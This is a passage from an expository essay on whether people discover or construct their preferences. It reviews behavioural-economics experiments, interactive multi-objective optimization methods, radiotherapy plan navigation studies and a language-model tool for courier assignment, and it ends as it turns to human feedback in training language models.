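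Some evidence supports Plott. People usually ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and List found that this gap was smallest among the most experienced traders in a sports card market (though people who trade a lot may have been different to begin with). *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments in which people who had lost money to money pumps avoided preference reversals in new tasks too, even when the new bets were imaginary and the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. Mostly they lowered their price for the long shot, which people's own choices had already shown to be too high.

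Participants may have found their real valuation of long shots or learned a rule against overpricing them. Loomes and colleagues also doubt that the finding applies to ordinary markets, where people rarely encounter a money pump except in a confidence trick. They therefore asked how a market without money pumps could correct mistakes.

Suppose ten people bid for a mug, and the highest bidder buys it for the amount of the second-highest bid. The mug is worth $5 to Tom, but he bids $8.

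| Second-highest bid, if Tom's is highest; otherwise the second-highest of all | What happens to Tom | Reason to change his bid |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | He buys for less than the mug is worth to him | None |
| $6 | He buys for more than it is worth to him | He has lost $1 |
| $9 | Others outbid him | None |

The market corrects Tom only when his mistake costs him money. Loomes and colleagues show that people can go on bidding too much or too little even after many rounds. The hypothesis does predict that errors will disappear among the traders whose bids set the price.

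In their own experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank as people repeated the market, but preference reversals continued, even when the analysis focused on the traders who set prices. Sugden reports that he and his collaborators often found other departures from standard theory that persisted after repeated practice with real incentives. Unless Plott's hypothesis specifies how much practice is enough, no experiment could count against it, because a defender could always say that the participants needed more.

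Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used economics to explain consistent choices and psychology to explain only the mistakes. He drew a comparison with eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Likewise, the process that makes Ines's answers drift might also keep them steady when her surroundings don't change.

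### Learning a preference or copying a price

Ines could also settle on €10 because other tenants pay about that much. Loomes and colleagues call this *shaping*. People who are unsure what something is worth to them move their valuations toward the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no relevant information.

Shaping, in which people move their bids toward the prices they see, can look exactly like discovery of their own preferences. In an auction where the second-highest bid sets the price, the price is higher than most bids, so people who copy it raise their bids. In a selling auction where the second-lowest offer sets the price, the price is lower than most offers, so people who copy it ask for less. The gap between buying and selling prices closes, although nobody has learned more about what the item is worth to them.

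The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the auction rule. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran auctions with ten people in which the ninth-highest bid, or the ninth-lowest offer, set the price, so buyers now saw low prices and sellers saw high ones. If repetition helped people discover what a mug was worth to them, the gap should still have closed. Instead, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised their asking prices.

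Other evidence on shaping is more mixed. List and Shogren found only a small effect in auctions for sandwiches that might contain pathogens, and none when people had fuller information about what they were buying. By contrast, in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) manipulated people's price expectations and price feedback, and found that both affected valuations. Like the anchored prices for unpleasant sounds, these effects persisted through further market experience, though to varying degrees.

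This suggests that we can tell a discovered preference from a habit by giving people different histories at random and comparing their later choices. For example, a city could assign newcomers by lottery to apartments downtown or in the suburbs, then let them all choose again from the same list some years later. The two groups' average trade-off rates should be about the same if experience uncovered rates they had when they arrived, but should still differ if people only grew used to where they live. Both groups need to have similar incomes and families by then, since a change in circumstances is a good reason for a different rate.

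### Dispositions toward things not yet met

Itamar Simonson, who ran the beer experiment, argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences. He thought many of the classic results came from people's difficulty in judging absolute values, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. He proposed that people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them and have the most influence when people experience a product. For example, many people may have been disposed to like a motion-sensitive game controller before Nintendo made one, even though nobody yet had a preference for it.

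Kivetz and colleagues prefer to speak of dispositions toward broad qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness. A child who has never eaten chocolate can already have a taste for sweet things and will prefer chocolate to broccoli after trying both. A computer buyer may have always wanted speed but still have to work out in the shop how much a faster processor matters. On this account, Ines already disliked long trips but may have only just formed her rate in euros.

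Habit is easier to rule out here than in Plott's case, because people can't have a habit involving something they have never encountered. An experimenter could measure how much people like sweet things, then give them an unfamiliar sweet food in randomly assigned settings. If the earlier measure predicted their reactions in every setting, they must have had some relevant disposition before they tried the food. It might still be a habit formed on other sweet foods, but the new food didn't create it.

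A single enthusiastic reaction is much weaker evidence of an inherent preference. Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Simonson, admit that researchers can't easily test whether his sudden liking for a pillow came from an inherent preference or from some unnoticed feature of the shop. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that his notion of "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. It adds that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as how much they expect to enjoy it, so enjoyment isn't a test independent of context.

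Tversky and Simonson had written the two influences as a sum in 1993:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θg*(*x*, *S*)

Here *V* is the value that guides the choice of option *x* from menu *S*, *v* is the part that doesn't depend on the menu, *g* is the menu's contribution and *θ* is the weight on it. Experimenters observe choices, which depend on *V*. They can estimate *θ* by varying the menu, and they then take *v* to be whatever stayed constant across the menus they tried. That could include a bias common to all those menus, such as the effect of stating chances as percentages.

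### How practice makes answers steadier

In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) proposed that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop stable ones with experience. In their first study, 84 students earned points by listening to annoying sounds that varied in loudness and length. One group began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and a second also heard them. A third began with easy choices, in which one of the two sounds was plainly worse, and a fourth began with hard choices. Everyone then chose between sounds 45 times, heard each sound they chose, and divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show how much they liked each.

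Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final ratings. In the group that had begun by hearing the sounds, contradictions fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Contradictions fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that hard choices had stabilized preferences early. However, the groups did not differ significantly in total contradictions in any planned comparison. They differed more clearly in confidence, with students who had started with easy choices feeling surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones. The surer students were no more consistent, so confidence is poor evidence that someone has a settled trade-off rate.

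In another study, 39 students made 12 choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens. After each choice, they stated how much price, capacity and power mattered to them and gave a range of acceptable values around each figure. Over the 12 choices, the ranges narrowed and the students decided faster. Contradictions with their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second.

The students improved, but they began barely better than chance, since someone who picked one of three ovens at random would contradict their ratings about two-thirds of the time. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they would match better even if preferences were only drifting. Because the choices were compared with the students' own final ratings, the students would have looked more consistent whether they had found an old preference or settled into a new one. An experimenter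 could distinguish these two possibilities by randomly varying which ovens people saw first and comparing the weights they ended up with.

Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this kind of convergence from acquiring a taste. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. Their trade-off between sweetness and bitterness changes direction, whereas the microwave students only became more exact about theirs. It is hard to say that these drinkers preferred bitterness from the first sip and discovered this later, unless having a preference just means being someone who would develop it.

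### What a test-retest correlation measures

Researchers often measure stability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that each person was proportionally as far above or below the average the second time as the first. If the correlation is 0, there is no straight-line relationship between the two sets. In the following invented example, ten renters in two cities state how much extra rent they would pay for each minute cut from their trip.

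| Renter | First city, January | First city, June | Second city, January | Second city, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4 | €8 | €9.00 | €10.50 |
| 2 | €5 | €10 | €9.50 | €9.00 |
| 3 | €8 | €16 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 4 | €10 | €20 | €10.50 | €11.00 |
| 5 | €14 | €28 | €11.00 | €9.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | | 0 | |

In the first city the correlation is perfect, yet everyone's rate has doubled. If they chose from the agent's list, all five would pick a different apartment in June. The first two would switch from the suburb to the canal, and the other three from the canal to downtown. In the second city the correlation is zero, but nobody's rate has changed by more than €1.50, and all five would choose the canal apartment both times.

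The difference arises because a correlation compares people with one another. If each answer is a person's long-run rate plus a random wobble that is independent from one occasion to the next, the expected correlation is

*r* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is the variance of long-run rates between people and *W* is the variance of the wobble within each person. Suppose the long-run rates have a standard deviation of €5 and the wobble one of €2.50. Then *r* = 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8, which looks stable, although Ines could easily say €7.50 in January and €12.50 in June. In a city where people differ from one another half as much, the same wobble gives a correlation of 0.5.

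A high correlation also can't show whether people retrieved an answer, calculated it again or remembered what they had said last time. If the question biases people, it will probably bias them in the same way twice. In Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade's formula, *X* = *A* + *S* + *e*, two answers to the same question share both the general feeling *A* and the part *S* that belongs to that kind of response. If the variances of *A*, *S* and *e* are 2, 5 and 3, asking the same question twice would give a correlation of (2 + 5) / 10 = 0.7, while asking two different kinds of question, each with its own unrelated *S*, would give 2 / 10 = 0.2.

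Research on attitudes to risk shows a similar pattern. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni et al., 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than half a million people. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as drinking, and some had them make choices, such as between gambles. The self-reports were more stable over time than the choice tasks, although this varied with the kind of risk and with age. But the different measures agreed little with one another.

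Something lasting in people evidently affects their answers to these questions. It is less clear that this is a rate at which they trade safety for reward, since such a rate should show up in their choices between gambles as well as in their self-reports. How often someone drinks may also be stable because drinking is a habit. The choice tasks come closest to measuring a trade-off, but their results were the least stable, perhaps partly because a few choices between gambles give a noisy measure.

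### The same kidney patients on ten days

Changes in a person's answers are easier to see when researchers repeat individual questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. One experiment had 30 participants and another had 82, and they answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included some of the same cases, mixed with others. Researchers usually ask each question only once in surveys of this kind, and they want to use the answers to build moral judgments into software that helps allocate organs.

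On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average when asked again. They would have changed far more often if they had picked patients at random, so most of them already had something guiding their answers when they came to the later sessions. They changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide. A range of acceptable trade-off rates would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed rate if people make more mistakes when two patients are nearly equal.

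People could have looked more consistent than they were because they remembered their earlier answers. The sessions also repeated the same kind of choice, so they didn't test whether preferences stay the same when they are measured in a different way. Someone who chooses the younger patient ten times out of ten might still give age much less weight in a matching task.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people for their judgments about kidney allocation repeatedly, so that the answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views rather than fleeting ones. Averaging over sessions reduces the influence of a temporary bad mood, but it would not remove a bias that the question format creates every time. The same limit applies to asking people to rate an AI system's answers again.

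### Preferences that drift back after a decision

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) found in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* that preferences shift during a decision and later shift back. They had students imagine choosing between two jobs. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but little vacation and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. The other paid $800 above the average and offered more vacation, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle.

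Before hearing about the jobs, the students rated how desirable each of these features was, from −5 to 5. They repeated the ratings right after choosing and again later. Simon and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for how strongly they favored one job over the other. The table shows the average score in favor of the job each student chose. It also includes a second pair of jobs from a later experiment.

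| Students and jobs | Delay | Before the choice | Right after it | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 students, first pair | 1 week | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 82 students, first pair | Under 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Same 82 students, second pair | 10 minutes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

The students' ratings favored the job they later chose even before they knew it existed. Deciding then made the ratings favor it more strongly. This is some of the best evidence that people bring preferences to a choice, and Simon and colleagues describe the shift as an amplification of existing preferences.

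Ratings returned to their starting levels less consistently. In the experiment in the second row, the average rating had barely fallen after 15 minutes because students who had chosen the higher salary kept their inflated ratings. The other three groups in that experiment returned roughly to their starting ratings. The week-long experiment found no significant difference from the starting ratings, but with 28 students it could have missed a moderate one.

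Those 28 students also rated how much weight they gave to salary, vacation, commute and office, which is closer to a trade-off rate. On a scale from 0 to 8, the considerations for and against the job they would choose both started at 5.7. Right after the decision, the considerations for the job were at 5.9 and those against it were at 4.6. A week later, they were at 5.2 and 4.8. The gap had mostly closed, but the considerations against the job had regained little of their original weight.

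The experimenters had told students that both employers had moved out of state, so the students had no reason to keep thinking about the choice. Simon and colleagues expect that shifts may last longer when people return to a decision, as when a driver who regrets buying a car reconsiders every time he buys gas. They also expect more lasting changes when the features are new to a person, as they would be for Ines in her first month of commuting.

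## Choosing while moving along a Pareto front

The students in that experiment chose between two jobs whose features never changed. People who use optimization software often decide while the options change in response to what they say. Suppose the agent gives Ines a program that searches thousands of apartments using *multi-objective optimization*, which means finding solutions that do well on several goals at once. At some point it needs input on how she trades rent against travel time.

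The program could ask her for a rate at the start. If she enters €10 a minute, it returns the canal apartment and she never sees the others. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* that people find it hard to state weights before they know what is possible.

The weights also depend on how the program asks for them. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) studied students choosing a mode of transport. One standard method starts with a low score for the least important attribute and works up, while another starts with a high score for the most important and works down. The method that started low gave less weight to the least important attributes and more to the most important ones. Rezaei and colleagues think both methods make weights too even. They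 got more uneven weights from a third method, which compares every attribute with both the most and the least important one. Nobody knew the students' true weights, so the more uneven weights aren't necessarily more accurate, but at most one of the three methods can have given the correct weights.

Alternatively, the program could compute the whole Pareto front and let Ines pick her favorite, which she can do without a trade-off rate. This works for four apartments, but fronts can be very long. The test problems in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) had fronts averaging 162 solutions with two goals and 4,928 with three.

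In *interactive* optimization, the program repeatedly shows the user a solution or two and uses the user's reaction to decide where to search next. According to *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014), the aim is to guide the user's search rather than to work out exactly what the user prefers. A good method should therefore cope with inconsistent statements and help people develop preferences.

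### What each method asks for

Interactive methods differ mainly in the kind of answer they need. The table applies four of them to the agent's list of five apartments.

| Method | What the program asks | What Ines might answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | What rent and travel time would you like? | €1,150 and 20 minutes | It proposes the park apartment |
| NIMBUS | Starting from this apartment, what should improve and what may get worse? | From the canal apartment: a shorter trip, and the rent may rise to €1,250 | It proposes the park apartment |
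| Zionts–Wallenius | Which of these two do you prefer? | Canal over suburb, and canal over downtown | It infers a rate between €6 and €15 and keeps the canal apartment |
| NAUTILUS | Starting from a point worse than every good option, which way should we improve? | From €1,300 and 60 minutes to €1,250 and 40 minutes | The downtown and suburban apartments drop out of reach |

The Zionts–Wallenius method assumes that a weighted sum describes the user's preferences, so it can never propose the park apartment, which no weighted sum ranks first. NAUTILUS lets Ines improve both rent and travel time before she has to give anything up, and shows her which apartments each step rules out.

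The reference-point method uses a trade-off rate, though it may not appear to. No apartment meets both of Ines's wishes, so the program looks for the one whose worst shortfall is smallest, which requires comparing euros with minutes. Commonly, each shortfall is divided by the range of that goal on the front. Rents there span €450 and trips span 45 minutes, so €10 counts as much as one minute. The park apartment misses Ines's wishes by €50 and 10 minutes, so its worst shortfall is 10 minutes. The canal apartment's is 15 minutes, and the downtown apartment's is €150, which also counts as 15 minutes.

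If someone now lists a penthouse for €2,000 that is 10 minutes from work, it joins the front and the ranges become €1,150 and 50 minutes, so a minute counts as much as €23. The downtown apartment's €150 shortfall shrinks to the equivalent of 6.5 minutes, so the program proposes that apartment instead. The penthouse, which Ines would never rent, has changed the proposal much as a decoy changes a choice, but through the program's arithmetic rather than her psychology.

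### How sliders blend treatment plans

Radiotherapy is one of the main uses of software for exploring trade-offs. Physicians want a high dose in the tumor and a low dose in the organs around it, and they usually can't have both. Traditionally, a specialist called a dosimetrist tries different weights for these goals until the plan looks good, then shows it to the physician for approval.

With *Pareto navigation*, the software computes a few dozen plans by optimizing different weighted sums. The physician then explores mixtures of these plans with a slider for each goal. Suppose one plan gives the rectum an average dose of 40 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) and the bladder 30, and another gives them 30 and 44. Doses add up, so an equal mixture gives 35 and 37. Moving the rectum slider changes the proportions, and the picture of the doses updates immediately.

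The mixtures are approximations, and *Trading robustness* (2025) notes that their accuracy depends on how many plans the software has computed. The software must also convert the chosen mixture into a plan that the treatment machine can physically deliver. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, found that this conversion changed average doses by up to 0.7 gray and maximum doses by up to 1.8 gray. For one of their ten patients, it pushed the dose near the spinal cord over the limit, and the plan had to be redone.

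Computing the plans used to take too long for some same-day treatments. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto-optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2025) produced hundreds of plans for one type of radiosurgery in under two minutes. Faster computing gives the physician more of the front to explore, but the physician still has to decide where on it to stop.

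### Physicians judge their own plans two weeks later

*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested whether physicians could navigate to a treatment plan themselves. The study used 12 patients with brain tumors and 10 with prostate cancer, for whom dosimetrists had already made plans. Physicians who had treated these patients received anonymized data and a set of precomputed plans, but not the plan the hospital had used. They reached a plan in an average of 16 minutes for brain tumors, using about 15 sliders, and 10 minutes for prostate cancer, using about 9.

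Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plan for each patient with the dosimetrist's, without knowing which was which. A physician who had not made any of the plans also compared the prostate plans.

| Cases | Who compared the plans | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | The physician who had used the sliders | 3 | 6 | 3 |
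| Prostate | The physician who had used the sliders | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate | Another physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Across both cancers, physicians preferred the dosimetrist's plan 12 times and their own 5 times. If the sliders had let them find the trade-off they already wanted, they should mostly have preferred their own plans. The 12–5 split isn't statistically significant, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. Thirteen of the 17 preferences were only slight, and the physicians considered every plan acceptable.

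The physicians may have had trouble telling good plans apart. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021) had a physician and a medical physicist score 65 plans from 1 to 7, then score them again at least a month later. One gave the same score 52% of the time and the other 40%. But each person's two scorings agreed on whether a plan was acceptable much more often, 97% and 86% of the time. We would expect this from people who hold a range of acceptable trade-offs, though random error in a seven-point score would look similar.

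Müller and colleagues added the second physician to check whether the preferences were stable, but a different person's opinion can't show whether the first physician had changed their mind. Two physicians can also agree on most cases even when their totals favour opposite options. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, one oncologist preferred the automated plan in five of eight cases and another in three of the same eight, but they agreed on six.

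The physicians' prostate plans differed from the dosimetrists' in a consistent direction, so random error doesn't explain everything. The physicians' plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses and gave up some coverage of the target area. Howard and colleagues cite another study in which oncologists also gave up more coverage to protect the rectum than dosimetrists or physicists did. So the physicians seem to have had a goal in mind while using the sliders, even though they later tended to prefer plans with a different emphasis.

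One possible reason is that the sliders couldn't produce the plan the physicians would have liked best. Dosimetrists could adapt their settings to each patient, while the physicians worked with plans from a standard template. Each slider also controls only one number, so a physician who wants to remove a small area of high dose may have to lower the dose elsewhere in the same organ. If the sliders couldn't produce the dosimetrist's plan, a physician could prefer it later without any change in preferences.

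The physicians also had little practice. Their average time for prostate plans fell from 13 minutes in the first half of the cases to 7 in the second. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* also reports that results vary with the physician's experience of navigation. But Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, found that novice planners could make clinically acceptable plans with this kind of software. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Müller's physicians made acceptable plans too.

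Müller and colleagues think the dosimetrists did well because they were experienced and worked closely with the physicians. If so, the physicians may have had fairly stable preferences, which the dosimetrists had learned over years of getting plans approved. A few minutes with sliders may have captured those preferences less well.

Finally, the physicians may have formed their preferences while navigating. As they moved the sliders, they saw each gain next to the loss that came with it, and one physician remarked "that was a good deal" after a move. Whether a move is a good deal depends on the plan before it, but two weeks later the physicians saw only two finished plans, without the moves that led to them. For one brain tumor, the physician wanted to navigate again to reach the average of the two plans.

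The study can't separate these explanations, because the physicians didn't compare the plans right after navigating. If they had preferred their own plans that day and the dosimetrists' two weeks later, this would suggest their preferences had shifted. If they had preferred the dosimetrists' plans from the start, poor sliders or lack of practice would be more likely explanations. Adding the dosimetrist's plan to the set physicians could reach would help distinguish poor sliders from lack of practice.

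The options can also vary by chance. Howard and colleagues generated the plans for one patient ten times with identical settings. In seven runs, the software showed a dose goal for some of the throat muscles as achievable, and in the other three it showed the goal as out of reach. A physician with fixed preferences could therefore choose a different plan on a second attempt.

### Two choices about couriers

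The evidence on couriers comes from the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where Ceyhan works. ParetoChat lets people ask for solutions in ordinary language, such as "find a solution between 2 and 3." A language model turns each request into weights, priorities or target values, which an optimization program uses to compute the solution.

In one test, Ceyhan used past data from a city, covering 349 orders and 284 couriers. The program assigned orders to couriers while trying to reduce late deliveries, late pickups, and the time couriers spent traveling to pick up food. There were no late pickups in the four solutions below.

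| Solution | Request | Total delivery delay | Total travel time to pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minimize delivery delay | 144 min | 381 min |
| 7 | Find another solution around 4 | 158 min | 350 min |
| 1 | Find a balancing solution | 166 min | 340 min |
| 4 | Find a solution between 2 and 3 | 177 min | 329 min |

Suppose a manager's trade-off rate is *r*, the number of minutes of courier travel worth one minute of delivery delay. Going from solution 2 to solution 7 adds 14 minutes of delay and saves 31 minutes of travel, so the manager should prefer solution 7 if 14*r* is less than 31, which means *r* is below about 2.2. Going from solution 1 to solution 4 adds 11 minutes of delay and saves 11 minutes of travel, which is worthwhile only if *r* is below 1, so the two choices together put bounds on the rate.

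| Solution 2 or 7? | Solution 1 or 4? | What this implies about *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Below 1 |
| 7 | 1 | Between 1 and 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | Above 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | No constant rate fits |

A manager who chose solutions 7 and 1 could narrow the bounds further by comparing those two, which are equally good at a rate of 1.25.

Choosing solutions 2 and 4 would be hard to explain even if the manager's rate varied. People usually mind an extra minute of delay more when the delay is already long. Solutions 1 and 4 have more delay, so the rate should be higher when comparing them, but these choices would require it to be lower. They would suggest that the manager made a mistake or that the manager's preference changed between questions.

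The other three pairs of answers would be consistent with a fixed rate, but they wouldn't prove that the manager had one beforehand. The manager might also find the numbers hard to judge. Fourteen minutes of delay is less than three seconds per order if all customers share it, but it could mean one customer gets a cold dinner.

The program also sets trade-off rates that nobody has stated. When the user asked for a balanced solution, the language model gave all three goals equal weight, which made a minute of delay worth a minute of travel. At that rate, solutions 1 and 4 are equally good because each totals 506 minutes. A user who then asks for small changes to solution 1 is working from a trade-off that came from how the program interpreted "balancing."

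The program sometimes misinterpreted requests. In another city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay. The language model used a weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on delay, which gave a delay of 288 minutes. The user asked again and got the same solution, then asked a third time and got 285 minutes with a weight of 0.9. The model gave delay absolute priority only after the user named the technical method for this. The earlier weights therefore did not accurately represent the user's preferences.

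### Simulated users with fixed values

Ceyhan also compared ParetoChat with a reference-point method and NIMBUS, using a language model in place of the human user. A formula scored every solution. The model received the score of each solution it was shown, but not the formula, and then generated requests for better solutions.

ParetoChat's simulated user looked at five to seven solutions on average, compared with about nine to 25 for the other methods, but the results were less reliable. On problems with three goals and a weighted-sum formula, it found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. This rose to 9 when Ceyhan told the simulated user to try at least 15 times.

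These tests measure how well a method finds the best solution for someone with fixed values. They can't show whether people have fixed values, because the formula never changed during a run. Ceyhan acknowledges that real preferences may be incomplete, depend on context and develop during the search.

Adding errors to the simulation doesn't solve this problem. *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (2018) simulates a user whose scores are a fixed "golden" value function multiplied by random noise. The noise is programmed to shrink to zero by the end of the search, so the user's growing consistency is built into the simulation.

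Shavarani and colleagues let the simulated user's values change, and developed ways to detect the change and discard outdated answers. This improved the solutions in their experiments. It is harder to know which of a real person's answers are outdated. If Ines's later answers contradict her earlier ones, she may have learned something, but she may also be tired or influenced by the last apartment she saw.

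### Where the search starts

If people build preferences as they go, the starting point of a search could affect where it ends. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested this on a problem with three goals. The starting point influenced the final choices of people who used the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect on people who could search freely. Buchanan and Corner suggest that a method's structure determines how strongly people anchor on the starting point.

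A method that narrows the search after every answer can produce such an effect even if the starting point has no psychological influence. Suppose Ines would accept any rate from €8 to €14, and the program first has her compare the canal apartment with one that costs €1,220 and is 15 minutes from work. The two are equally good at €11 a minute, so she could choose either. If she picks the canal apartment, the program infers a rate below €11 and stops showing apartments that only a higher rate would justify. If she picks the other one, it infers a rate above €11. A different first pair might have led to a different result. In a free search, she could return to apartments she had passed over.

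Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied starting points in a problem much like hers. They asked 320 people in six European countries to imagine choosing an apartment by its rent and its distance from work. They used midvalue splitting to find out how much different rents mattered to people. Rents ranged from €700 to €1,500, and each person looked for the rent in between at which a drop from €1,500 to that rent was worth as much as a drop from that rent to €700.

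An analyst using this method normally begins by suggesting a midpoint. Sun and colleagues varied the suggestions at random. In the table, a midpoint of 0 is the lowest rent or distance in the person's range and 1 is the highest.

| Suggested rents | Average midpoint for rent | Average midpoint for distance | Calculated value of a test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €860, then €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
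| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| €860, then €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| €1,340, then €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| €1,340, then €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The lowest and highest groups differ by €56 on the full range of rents. This difference is modest, but it could change which of two nearly equal apartments someone chooses. Unlike the random digits in price experiments, an analyst's suggestion may look like expert advice, so some people may have had a reason to follow it.

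The last column is a check on consistency. Before the suggestions, participants had adjusted three apartments until they found them equally good. Two of these had a value of 0.5 by construction, so the third should have too. Its average value was higher in every group, even when nobody had suggested a midpoint. People's direct judgments therefore disagreed with the values calculated from their other answers, more so after high suggestions.

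Giving no suggestion, or one from each end, reduced the influence of the starting point. Sun and colleagues stress that there is no true value function to compare the results with, so this doesn't mean the remaining answers were accurate. The method is also difficult, and they excluded 84 of the 440 people they recruited for giving impossible answers or the same answer for every midpoint.

### What it means when a search settles

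A search *converges* when the solutions stop changing and the user is satisfied. A simple model shows how a search can converge without the program having found what the user wanted all along.

Suppose Ines begins with a rate of €10 a minute, and each round the program moves its estimate halfway toward her current rate. If her rate is fixed, the estimate approaches €10 wherever it starts. But suppose her rate also moves a quarter of the way toward the program's estimate each round, because the apartments on the screen affect what seems reasonable to her.

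| Ines's rate | Program starts at | Program after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Both end at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | €6 | €8.00 | €9.00 | €9.50 | €10.00 |
| Fixed | €18 | €14.00 | €12.00 | €11.00 | €10.00 |
| Moves | €6 | €8.00 | €8.50 | €8.63 | €8.67 |
| Moves | €18 | €14.00 | €13.00 | €12.75 | €12.67 |

In general, if Ines moves by a fraction *a* of the gap in each round and the program by a fraction *b*, they end at

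(*b* × Ines's starting rate + *a* × the program's starting rate) / (*a* + *b*)

The program's starting rate affects the result unless *a* is zero. All four searches converge, and Ines is content each time. At €8.67 she prefers the canal apartment to the €1,220 one, but at €12.67 she prefers the €1,220 one.

The searches also converge faster when her rate moves. The gap shrinks by three-quarters in each round, compared with half when her rate is fixed, because both sides are closing it. Quick agreement between user and program can therefore mean that the program has influenced the user.

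A better test compares people whose searches start in different places, as when a lottery assigns newcomers to different apartments. Even if both groups end up with the same average rate, they may not have had it before they searched. Both may have learned the same facts about the market, or the way the program displayed the apartments may have biased them equally.

### Designing for people who may not have a rate

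This suggests that a program should vary its starting point. It could let Ines search once from the suburban apartment and once from the downtown one. If the two searches end at different apartments, it can report a range of rates and show her the apartments that are best at some rate in that range. She will remember the first search during the second, so developers should also randomly assign users to starting points and compare the groups.

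The program should show the range each goal can reach before the user sets a target or a weight. The sliders in Howard's study do this, and they update the remaining ranges after every move. Because repeated runs can give different ranges, the program should also recompute the plans before reporting to a physician that a goal is impossible. For couriers, it would help to show how many customers get their food late as well as the total minutes.

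Users should be able to return freely to earlier options. Ceyhan cites earlier work by Korhonen and Wallenius, who observed that people reconsider options they have discarded and learn what they want during the search. The software in Howard's study can undo the last slider move, but Ines may want to return to an apartment she saw half an hour ago, so the program should keep everything she has seen.

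A program should also distinguish exploring from stating a preference. *ALMo* (2026), a system for planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, lets clinicians change their target doses and limits. It treats every change as a ranking of the plans on the screen and learns the clinician's "hidden preferences" from these rankings. Its designers recognize that a clinician may only want to understand what a change would do. If the program counts that as a preference, it will steer the search toward something the clinician was only curious about. A simple remedy is to ask whether the user wants to keep a change or just look.

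A program can check a result by asking some questions again in a different form. *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface* (2026) describes treatment planning software that combines navigation with comparisons of two plans at a time. A physician could navigate to a plan and then compare it with one from elsewhere on the front, once immediately and once the next day. The questions should include some close calls, because easy ones would not reveal whether the physician's preference covers a range of plans.

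The extra checks add time to navigation, which alone took an average of 27 minutes per patient in Howard's study. Korhonen and Wallenius found that people often stop after a few rounds. It makes sense to save the checks for decisions where the best option changes within the user's range, or where the result will apply to other people.

Some developers already plan to reuse people's choices in this way. Ceyhan wants to infer managers' preferences from their ParetoChat sessions and use them to assign couriers in real time. In *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*, two hospitals each navigated plans for 10 patients to set up an automated system, then tested it on 20 others. The test included a blind review comparing the automated plans with those the patients had originally received. Such a review can reveal a setting that looked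 good only during navigation.

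## Human feedback used to train language models

Language model developers also reuse people's choices, on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and those judgments shape how the model later answers everyone else.

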